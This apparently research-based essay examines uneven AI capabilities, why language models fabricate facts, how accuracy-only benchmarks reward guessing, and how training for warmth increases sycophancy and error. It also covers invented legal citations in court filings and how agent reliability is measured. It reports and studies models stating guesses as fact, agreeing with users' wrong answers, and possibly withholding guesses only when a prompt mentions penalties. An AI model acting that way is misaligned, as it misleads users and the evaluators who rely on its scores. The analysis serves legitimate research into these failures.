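Current models' abilities are uneven partly because reinforcement learning favours mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Toner contrasts these with arranging a family's summer camps, which involves dates, reviews and the plans of the children's friends. The task doesn't require great intellect, but it's hard to write a program that scores the result.

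*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) turns this into a mathematical theory. It treats training as a limited budget of adjustments to the network and proves that if developers keep concentrating the budget on a few abilities, the gains across abilities must differ by at least a certain amount. Improving one ability then holds back the others, unless they share enough structure for progress to carry over.

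A simplified example shows how much that exception matters. Suppose that 90% of training goes to mathematics and 10% to planning. If nothing carries over, mathematics gains nine times as much as planning. If half of the direct progress in each carries over to the other, mathematics gains 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 and planning gains 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, less than a twofold difference. Any forecast depends on how much carries over in real models, which the proof does not establish.

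Training data also cover some things much more thoroughly than others. Books and web pages contain a great many facts, but writers seldom mention that a ball is still there after it rolls behind the sofa. This probably partly explains why models are better at recalling facts than at grasping object permanence. Missing context also makes models' abilities uneven once they are in use. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Toner says that a programmer can paste the relevant code into a model, whereas the context of most jobs is messy and scattered across an organisation.

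Another problem is generalisation, which means applying what one has learned to new cases. The Yale Review quotes Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. If he is right, training on more kinds of task will fill the gaps that developers know about but leave others.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* examined one way uneven abilities can arise. Failures inside a large model are hard to trace because nobody knows which intermediate results the model needs, so the researchers built a small task where they did know. A network saw a board of records and had to predict the category of the next board. The right prediction depended on a sum from the current board and a mode carried over from earlier ones. The network learned to compute the sums through training on prediction,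 but its ability was uneven, which accounted for some but not all of its bad predictions. A large model might likewise develop uneven ability in a skill that its training rewards only indirectly, though an experiment on one artificial task can't establish that.

### Why unevenness misleads people

People judge what a model can do partly by what they have seen it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), the economists Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan and the computer scientist Keyon Vafa showed people whether a model had answered one question correctly and asked how likely it was to answer another correctly. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' successes did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

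Simple arithmetic explains that last finding. Suppose a weak model fails so visibly that people trust it only with easy questions, and it gets 95% of them right. A stronger model answers some hard questions brilliantly, so people ask it everything, and it gets 85% right. The stronger model may be better on every kind of question and still have three times the error rate, because it is asked harder questions. People can usually infer from someone's success on a hard problem that they can solve easier ones, since a person who can integrate a function can almost certainly add, but one impressive answer from a model is weaker evidence of its other abilities.

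Gans (2026) argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that generative AI differs from other imperfect technologies in that its flaws are local and hard to see, which makes even a good model difficult to use productively.

The harm from unevenness depends on how much the user knows. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, imagines a job in which output is the product of how well each task goes, so one bad task ruins the result. Suppose a person does each of three tasks with 80% success, while an AI system manages 99% on two and 30% on the third. Alone, the person finishes the job properly 51% of the time and the AI system 29%. If the person knows to take only the third task and leaves the other two to the AI system, the rate rises to 78%. Unevenness is useful in that case because the combination relies on the tasks the AI system does best.

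But somebody has to know which task is the third one, and the consultants who chose the wrong brand didn't. Coey suggests that AI might eventually learn to pass a task to a person exactly when the person would do it better. He also notes that some jobs don't divide neatly, so an employer has to give AI the tasks it does badly along with the ones it does well, which reduces the gains.

### Will the unevenness last?

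Toner expects models to keep improving and to keep failing in important ways. Besides the difficulty of checking answers and supplying context, she says, some uses of AI involve opponents. Nobody is trying to trick the AI that a scientist uses for research, but a company's public chatbot has to cope with hackers, and an army has to cope with an enemy. She also says that some work depends on hands-on experience. Her husband, a chemist, spends much of his time building parts and finding out why they don't quite work, and she doubts that a system without such experience could advise him over a video call as well as an old laboratory scientist could.

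These reasons are persuasive about where AI will be useful, but they support the critics' case less than they seem to. A bank can tell in advance that fraudsters will attack its chatbot, and a chemist knows which work must be done by hand. Because people can foresee such gaps, the gaps could last for decades without making AI unpredictable in the way that Schneier, Sanders and Wooldridge describe.

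The opposing view is that general training will fill the gaps. Toner describes several versions, including one in which companies can soon hire AI as a "drop-in remote worker" that does whatever a person at a computer can do, and another in which AI automates AI research and then fixes its own remaining faults. For her, the purest example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high-school student and extends the line to an automated AI researcher. She told ChinaTalk that smooth, rapid progress could still happen, although it isn't her best guess.

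Coey argues for this side without extrapolating from a trend. Evolution gave people the ability to recognise faces, use language and understand one another, and AI has steadily matched or passed them at such skills. He sees no reason why scientific taste and judgment should be different, although people often assume that the remaining gaps lie in evolved abilities that will be especially hard for machines. His argument weakens the case for any permanent gap but doesn't show when a particular gap will close. Coey himself observes that the best performance keeps rising while the worst remains well below human level.

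Results from 2026 suggest that models' weak spots have become less severe in several areas, but there is little sign that they are disappearing. Models improved quickly at mathematics and at tasks from OpenAI's own research, and those that reason at length are less affected by irrelevant details than those that don't. But OpenAI's agents were still far better at some research tasks than at others, and the capability profiles showed the same weak spots in stronger and weaker systems.

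Nobody has yet published a study that follows the strongest models over several generations and records how often they solve one version of a task but fail another that people find equivalent. Such a study would settle whether the critics' premise holds. Broad scores can't replace it, because a model might become strong in all ten of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list and still get an arithmetic problem wrong when it includes an irrelevant detail, such as some of the kiwis being small.

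Even if AI's abilities stay uneven, waiting for them to even out before taking AI seriously would be a mistake. Coey points out that by the time a very uneven system reaches human level at what it does worst, its average performance will be far above human level. Someone who judges AI by its silliest mistakes will therefore be among the last to notice the change. But Toner told ChinaTalk that if some parts of AI research stay hard for AI, a sudden leap of ten years' progress in six months becomes less likely, and governments have more time to adapt.

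## Why do models state falsehoods with confidence, and has it improved?

Models often answer questions when they don't know the answer, which makes the gaps in their knowledge more harmful than if they declined. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. They asked three times and got three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

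This is fabrication, a false statement that a model presents as fact, though most researchers call it hallucination. The birthday example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which gives one of the most detailed explanations so far. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper argues that the first stage of training, on text, makes some falsehoods almost unavoidable, and that later training fails to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing.

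### Why learning from text produces errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would fabricate even if every sentence it learned from were true, though false statements in the training text do make the problem worse. The proof compares producing true statements with recognising them, which ought to be easier.

Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now set a quiz in which half the items are valid statements from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the quiz. Count it as calling a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let m be the share of quiz items it gets wrong, and let err be the probability that it produces an error when it writes a statement itself. Then

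err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of real text that those statements make up. It should be small after the first stage of training, because a model with a gap could predict text better by scaling those probabilities up or down, and training makes that kind of adjustment.

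The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to fail the quiz. A model can accept a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model accepts it only if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, so the model would write it at least twice as often as the quiz contains it. Or the model can reject a true statement because it gave it a low probability. If real text contains many such statements, a model with a small δ must give a similar total probability to statements below the cut-off. Very little of that total can go to true statements, since there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

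The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose the training text leaves out someone's date of birth. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and a model with no information about which is right gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false. It is correct about the false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the quiz, so m is 0.5. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

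A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be close to 1 because it would give nearly all its probability to a sentence that real text seldom contains. It would be very bad at predicting text, which is all the first stage of training rewards.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the researchers can estimate the error rate without a quiz. Let s be the share of N training facts that appear exactly once, and |E| the number of wrong answers to each question. With a probability of at least 99%,

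err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If a fifth of the birthdays in a billion training facts appear only once, the two middle terms subtract about one percentage point, so the minimum error rate is roughly 19% when δ is negligible. The paper rounds this to a rule of thumb that a model trained on such data can be expected to fabricate at least 20% of the birthdays it states.

A model could memorise a fact it had seen once, but the bound uses such facts only to estimate how many others are missing from the training text, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 are the only ones of their species in the catch, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably do not appear at all, and the model can only guess at those. It rarely gets a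 country's capital wrong, because capitals appear in the text many times.

The theory doesn't explain invented references well, though they are the most notorious kind of fabrication. Books and articles are mentioned repeatedly, so few references should appear only once, yet models often invent them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in Nature, suggests that a neural network is simply worse than a database at storing titles. It explains miscounted letters in a similar way. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, because it receives text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and found one. Better models can avoid errors of that kind, but they still can't work out a person's birthday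 from text that doesn't mention it.

### Why tests reward guessing

The bound applies to a model straight after its training on text. Developers then train it further, and Kalai and colleagues accept that this has reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They attribute the remaining falsehoods to grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess might earn the point and "I don't know" cannot, so a model gets the best expected score by always answering.

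Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions. The first declines to answer the other 400. The second guesses at them and gets 40 right. A leaderboard would show 60% for the first and 64% for the second, even though the second gave its users 360 false answers.

The researchers checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on real conversations, but under its marking guide, "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

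Results from two OpenAI models show how accuracy scores can favor a model that gives more wrong answers. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure, such as the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. According to the Nature version, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini, a later model, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. Most people would prefer GPT-5-mini, but it ranks lower on accuracy.

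This shows that scoring by accuracy can favour a model that guesses when it is unsure. It doesn't show how much of today's fabrication comes from grading, because the researchers didn't train two otherwise identical models under different marking schemes. Blaming the tests also suits a developer, though OpenAI advertises its results on several of the tests it criticises. Developers can resist the incentive, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which gives up accuracy to make far fewer errors.

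### The penalty rule

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model the price in advance. Choose a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has a probability c of being right can then expect to score

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. With t set at 0.9, an error costs 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A model that is exactly 90% sure expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so it makes no difference whether it answers. At 80% it expects to lose a whole point by answering.

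| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty (t = 0) | Errors cost 1 (t = 0.5) | Errors cost 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −7.00 |

Some exams have long penalised wrong answers. India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, does so, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the confidence threshold for answering, and that established benchmarks should adopt the rule, because developers can ignore a separate test for fabrication. When the threshold is stated, one model can do best under every marking scheme by adjusting how often it answers. With a hidden threshold, a model that rarely guesses does best under some schemes and one that often guesses does best under others, so the ranking depends on which scheme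 the examiner picked.

The Nature version concedes a weakness in the rule, which is that people seldom attach a threshold to their questions. The right threshold also depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and an invented acronym does much less damage than an invented weight limit for a lift. A model could also learn to withhold uncertain answers only when a prompt mentions penalties, and keep stating guesses as fact the rest of the time.

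### How often do current models fabricate?

People often confuse two error rates. The first is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. The second looks only at the questions the model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those where it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Learning more facts lowers the first rate even if the model never learns to decline, so the second is the better measure of bluffing.

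In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran four companies' leading models on SimpleQA. They report two average scores for each model. The score with no penalty is the share of questions it got right, and the score with a one-point penalty is the share right minus the share wrong. The remaining figures come from subtraction. Because the reported scores are rounded, the last column could be off by a few points.

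| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave the fewest wrong answers because it answered many questions correctly. When it didn't have the right answer, though, it almost always made one up, and it did so more often than any other model tested. Claude Opus 4.5 had the fewest correct answers but gave about as few wrong ones as Gemini, because it declined to answer a third of the questions. On questions too obscure for both models, a user would get a false answer from Gemini nearly every time and from Claude about half the time.

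These rates are much higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation, because the questions covered obscure subjects, such as nineteenth-century vice presidents, that most people don't ask about. The researchers also used each model's default settings and warn that the comparison isn't controlled.

The blog Live in the Future reports results for somewhat newer models on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis. It gives a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. According to the blog, GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, so the 86% must be a share of the 43% it didn't get right. That makes about 37% of all its answers false, or roughly two false answers for every three true ones. The blog instead divides 86 by 57 and wrongly concludes that GPT-5.5 gives about one and a half false answers for every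 true one.

That is still a lot of false answers from a leading model of 2026. The two tests use different questions, so comparing them can't show a trend. In both, Anthropic's models were the least likely to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, while OpenAI's larger models still gave a wrong answer to most of the questions they couldn't get right. The Nature version, citing the companies' own safety reports, says that fabrication has fallen substantially since the early models. It also credits the report on Claude Opus 4.6 for including a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error, so at least one developer has begun to publish results that penalise guessing. All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, whose mathematical results are little evidence of how it responds when it doesn't know the answer.

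### Can a model learn to decline?

Some critics think the fault is inherent in current models. Choi called odd failures an unavoidable side effect of brute-force scale, and the announcement of Wooldridge's lecture described current systems as unaware of the limits of their knowledge. If models had no awareness at all of those limits, no marking scheme could help, because they would have no basis for choosing which questions to decline.

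GPT-5-mini is good evidence against the strict version. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would count and that it should guess if unsure, it almost entirely stopped declining to answer. It got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and o4-mini scored nearly the same under that instruction (20.2% and 79.3%). So the two models knew about the same amount, and had differed earlier in how willing they were to guess.

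The same figures suggest that GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. Telling it to guess raised its share of right answers by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 56. If its other answers stayed much the same, only about 9% of the answers it had withheld would have been right, compared with 43% of those it had given. Even if it lacks understanding, the model had some usable signal of which questions it would probably get wrong. The comparison doesn't show which part of its training produced that signal.

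Even a crude method reduces errors in models that usually guess instead of saying "I don't know". The researchers had each of the four models in the table answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. They counted a disagreement as "I don't know". GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell by 7 percentage points. Gemini's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% and Grok's from 47% to 15%, while Claude's fell only from 30% to 20%. In most of the remaining errors, the model gave the same wrong answer twice.

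Models respond to stated penalties too, but not nearly enough. Telling models that an error would lose them a point raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had refused to answer every question.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that fabrication is avoidable because a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues prove the second point by describing a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never fabricates, but it would be of little use. But other theorists they cite have shown that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its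 training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

The critics are right that a model can't be both broad and infallible, but its developer largely controls how often it presents guesses as fact. A model can most easily decline to answer when the question has a one-line answer. In a biography or a legal brief, it has to leave out the one doubtful date or case and keep the rest. Success at SimpleQA, which asks short-answer questions, is weak evidence that it can do this.

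### Friendliness and error

Developers also train models to be pleasant, and this too can affect accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations with people in a warmer style, with more empathy and informality but the same intended content. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports 1,617 conversations. The researchers trained five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original.

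The tests covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Training the models to be warmer raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, in medicine. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is well above this average.

When users expressed sadness, the gap between the warm models' error rate and the originals' grew to 11.9 percentage points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to about 5 points when users were deferential. When users suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users sycophancy.

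Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out the most obvious alternative explanations. Warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the smallest Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, terse style, and the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

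The warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too, and all five models are now old. But the experiment shows that a model can keep its score on the usual tests and still give people more false answers, which makes those scores risky to rely on. Lack of knowledge also can't explain every confident error, because most of the warm models kept their general knowledge but used it less reliably when the truth was unwelcome.

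### The record in the courts

Invented legal citations are unusually well documented because judges record them in their decisions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Most of these decisions involve citations of cases that don't exist, but some involve false quotations or filings that misrepresent real cases.

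The list had 129 entries in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 712 that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the vendor blog Vaquill. Since mid-May it had grown by about five cases a day.

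The true number must be higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that many fabrications escape notice, judges don't mention all the ones they spot, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find.

None of this shows that models have got worse. The list leaves out filings in which lawyers used AI without trouble, so it can't give a failure rate. Each entry requires the three terms of the earlier formula for harm, which are a use (N), a failure (f) and a person who didn't catch it (1 − c), plus a judge who noticed. The list could therefore grow even while models fabricated less, if more lawyers used AI or judges became more suspicious. It does show that people often don't make the checks they should, even after years of publicity.

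The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in the first draft of his brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, though he won part of his motion. In the 2023 case that made the problem famous, Steven Schwartz and a colleague first stood by their false citations and then submitted copies of the supposed rulings, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin notes that the judge imposed the $5,000 penalty largely because they had persisted.

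Charlotin told AFP that citations are easy to fake because they all follow the same format, and that lawyers have to look up a citation to tell whether it is real because no lawyer knows every case. This fits Kalai and colleagues' distinction between patterns and arbitrary facts. A model learns the pattern of a citation far better than it learns the particular cases.

Having a model search a database of real cases before answering helps but doesn't solve the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found fabrication rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that run such searches. Kalai and colleagues would expect some fabrication, because a model that has learned to guess will also guess when its search finds nothing useful.

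### Hallucination, bullshit or lying?

The usual word, "hallucination", suggests a system that usually perceives the world correctly but sometimes misperceives it. Even Kalai and colleagues, who use the word, say that the model's error differs fundamentally from the human experience. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* defines as answering without enough knowledge, so that repeated answers tend to contradict one another. Both words imply that the fault is one of ability. They fit DeepSeek-V3's answers about Kalai's birthday well, since it gave a different date each time.

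The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater objected to this vocabulary in their 2024 article *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They took the term from Harry Frankfurt, who argued that a liar cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. They argue that a chatbot produces text that sounds right without regard to whether it is true, so its true statements are bullshit as much as its false ones. On this account, more knowledge wouldn't fix the fault, because the fault lies in what the system is for.

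Calling fabrication lying is a stronger accusation, because a liar must know the truth and say something else in order to mislead. Alignment researchers worry about such deliberate deception, but an invented birthday isn't evidence of it when the model has no true date to conceal.

On this evidence, no single word describes every case. A model that doesn't know a date lacks ability, but giving one anyway is closer to a failure of honesty. GPT-5-mini's two sets of results show that an instruction can cause this behaviour without changing what the model knows. "Bullshit" is a fair description of o4-mini, which answered nearly everything and was wrong three-quarters of the time. It fits GPT-5-mini less well under its ordinary instructions, because a system indifferent to truth would not be expected to withhold mainly false answers.

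## Do models give any warning before they fail?

GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, so the critics' third premise, that nothing signals a failure when it happens, is too strong if taken literally. But the questions were short and had one-line answers. Someone who asks an agent to process a refund or research a report needs to know how good the warnings are on longer tasks, and whether they come early enough to be useful.

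Researchers have tested whether you can predict a model's failures from the confidence it states, from how hard the task looks, or from whether its results change when it tries the same task again.

### Two tests of a confidence score

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, reports 80% confidence in each, and completes eight of them. It is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its success rate. But its confidence doesn't indicate which two tasks it failed, because it was 80% for all ten. Its confidence scores lack discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

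Princeton University's *Methodology*, which defines the measures used in a study described below, scores both from 0 to 1. For calibration, the researchers sort tasks into ten bins by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks, and subtract the result from 1. The tasks of the agent in the example all fall in one bin, where the gap is zero, so it scores 1.

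Discrimination is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. The agent's eight successes and two failures make 16 pairs. It gave the same confidence every time, so all 16 are ties and it scores 0.5, the same as random confidence would score on average.

A second agent also completes eight tasks out of ten, but it states 60% confidence on those eight and 50% on the two it fails. It separates successes from failures perfectly, but its calibration is poor, because the average gap between confidence and outcome is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42, for a score of 0.58. Its percentages are unreliable as literal probabilities, but a user who checks the least confident answers first will find both failures in the first two checks.

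The difference matters for the same reason it did with the invoices. If 1,000 cases contain 200 errors and the staff can check 300 cases, they will find about 60 errors with the first agent and all 200 with the second. The share of failures that someone catches, c in the earlier formula for harm, rises from 30% to 100% with no change in accuracy.

Calibration is still useful. A manager can use it to judge whether an agent is good enough to use at all and to estimate roughly how many errors to expect, though it doesn't help the clerk find them.

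### Is an easy question a safe one?

Without a useful confidence score, people tend to predict a model's failures from how hard a task looks. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this works for 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The models were from the GPT (OpenAI), LLaMA (Meta) and BLOOM (an open scientific collaboration) families. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, answering geography and science questions, and rearranging information, such as turning a patient's notes into an alphabetical list of prescribed drugs.

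The researchers asked people how hard they found such tasks, and used the answers to estimate what percentage of people would fail a task based on features such as the number of letters in an anagram. They then sorted the models' responses into right, wrong and avoided.

In all three families, the models that were larger and had more training from human feedback were right more often. They also avoided far fewer questions, and they gave wrong but sensible-looking answers to many of the questions they no longer avoided. People who checked the answers to difficult questions often missed the errors.

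Some of the early models' avoidance was accidental. Zhou and colleagues counted rambling as avoidance, even though a model can ramble without detecting that a question is too hard for it. But no user would mistake rambling for an answer, so it still served as a kind of warning, which later training removed.

Nearly all the models did worse as tasks got harder for people, so difficulty did predict errors. But there was almost never a level of difficulty low enough for a user to stop checking the answers. No LLaMA model got 60% right even on the easiest tasks. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, though it was almost perfect on the easiest science questions. The researchers describe a user who learns that a model can add 50-digit numbers, starts to treat it as a calculator, and then sees it fail at "Add 3913 and 92".

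This evidence is dated, since the newest model in the study is from 2023. GPT-5-mini's tendency to decline questions shows that developers can reverse the trend towards answering everything. The finding about easy questions has a more recent counterpart, though.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 problems in graduate microeconomics, each with one verified answer. Every problem also had a version with an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words added to a text of about 226. Each model attempted each version five times with a request to explain the answer and five times without. The models solved 58.7% of the original problems, and the irrelevant passage lowered the share of correct answers by 12.3 percentage points. Scores fell for 37 of the 38 models, while Claude Sonnet 4's was essentially unchanged, rising 0.2 points.

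In a separate conversation, each model rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table groups the results by the model's own rating of the original version.

| Model's rating of the problem | Right, original version | Right, with irrelevant passage | Drop in points | Drop as a share of the original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 67% | 49% | 18 | 26% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 68% | 53% | 14 | 21% |
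| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59% | 49% | 10 | 17% |
| 7.6 to 9.5 | 38% | 32% | 6 | 16% |

The models' difficulty ratings give some warning of failure, because the models did much worse on the problems they rated hardest. Below that level, the ratings give very little warning. The models failed a third of the problems they rated easiest, about the same share as in the next group, and the irrelevant passage hurt performance most on those easiest problems. A reviewer who concentrates on the problems a model rates hard will therefore miss many errors.

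The link between easier problems and greater damage is less certain than the size of the damage. If a model never solves a problem, an irrelevant passage can't lower its score, and such cases made up 42% of the hardest group, compared with 14% of the easiest. When Akimitsu left them out, the link weakened and was significant only at the 10% level, but the average damage rose to 17 points. When Akimitsu left out problems that a model solved less than a fifth of the time, the link was no longer statistically significant.

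Akimitsu says the damage is worst where the model is most confident, but a difficulty rating doesn't quite measure confidence. A student can call a question easy for the course and know that she will get it wrong. The models also rated the problems 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale when the irrelevant passage was included, but that difference could be chance.

The answers contained little warning of the additional errors. When asked for an explanation, the models gave one 93% of the time for the original problems and 92% with the passage added. The final answer followed from the working shown in 86% and 85% of cases. But the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 58% to 46%. A reader who checks only that the working is complete and consistent will therefore miss most of the additional errors.

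Asking again would seldom help either. The models were about as likely to repeat their answer across five attempts with the passage as without it. With the passage, models that reason at length by default were slightly less consistent and those with no extended reasoning mode were slightly more consistent, but both changes were under two points on a 100-point scale.

Akimitsu also concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. This seems to conflict with the tests in Bangla, where models that reasoned at length lost less accuracy, but the size of their advantage depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of correct answers. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the first group started from 66.5% and the second from 44.3%, so the reasoning models lost about a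 sixth of their correct answers and the others lost nearly a third. Only five models had no reasoning mode, so neither comparison is conclusive.

Akimitsu, the study's only author, used an AI model as the examiner, though a second AI examiner agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample. Akimitsu releases the problems only on request, to keep them out of training data. Few readers will therefore be able to check that the irrelevant passages really are irrelevant, and in some of the Apple team's altered questions they were not.

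### How the Princeton study measured reliability

Both experiments marked models' answers to questions. Measuring the reliability of agents is harder, because they take many steps and can do damage along the way. The most thorough attempt so far is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The Princeton University team includes Arvind Narayanan, and Mitchell drew on his work with Kapoor in her essay.

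They took their approach from engineers who build aircraft, nuclear reactors and railway signals. Those engineers look beyond average performance and ask whether a system does the same thing every time, how it copes when conditions change, whether its failures are predictable, and how bad the worst one could be. Aviation, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By contrast, when ten journalists asked the same question of a chatbot that New York City had launched to advise businesses, they got different answers, all wrong.

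The researchers turned these concerns into twelve measurements in four groups.

| Dimension | What they measured | How |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Success or failure, types of action, order of actions, cost and time | Repeat each task five times and compare the runs |
| Robustness | Response to tool failures, to changed data formats, and to reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the change by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
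| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that blends the two | Compare the agent's stated confidence with the result |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | Have an AI judge read the record of the agent's actions |

They tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. One set of tasks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. People usually get more than 90% of such questions right. In the other, τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline and deals with a simulated customer. It succeeds only if the bookings database ends up exactly as it should. They used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

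The measure of consistency that matters most to a user is whether the agent succeeds every time or fails every time. Let p be the share of runs in which it succeeds at a task. The variance of a series of passes and failures is p(1 − p), which is zero when all the runs agree and reaches its maximum of 1/4 when half of them succeed. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

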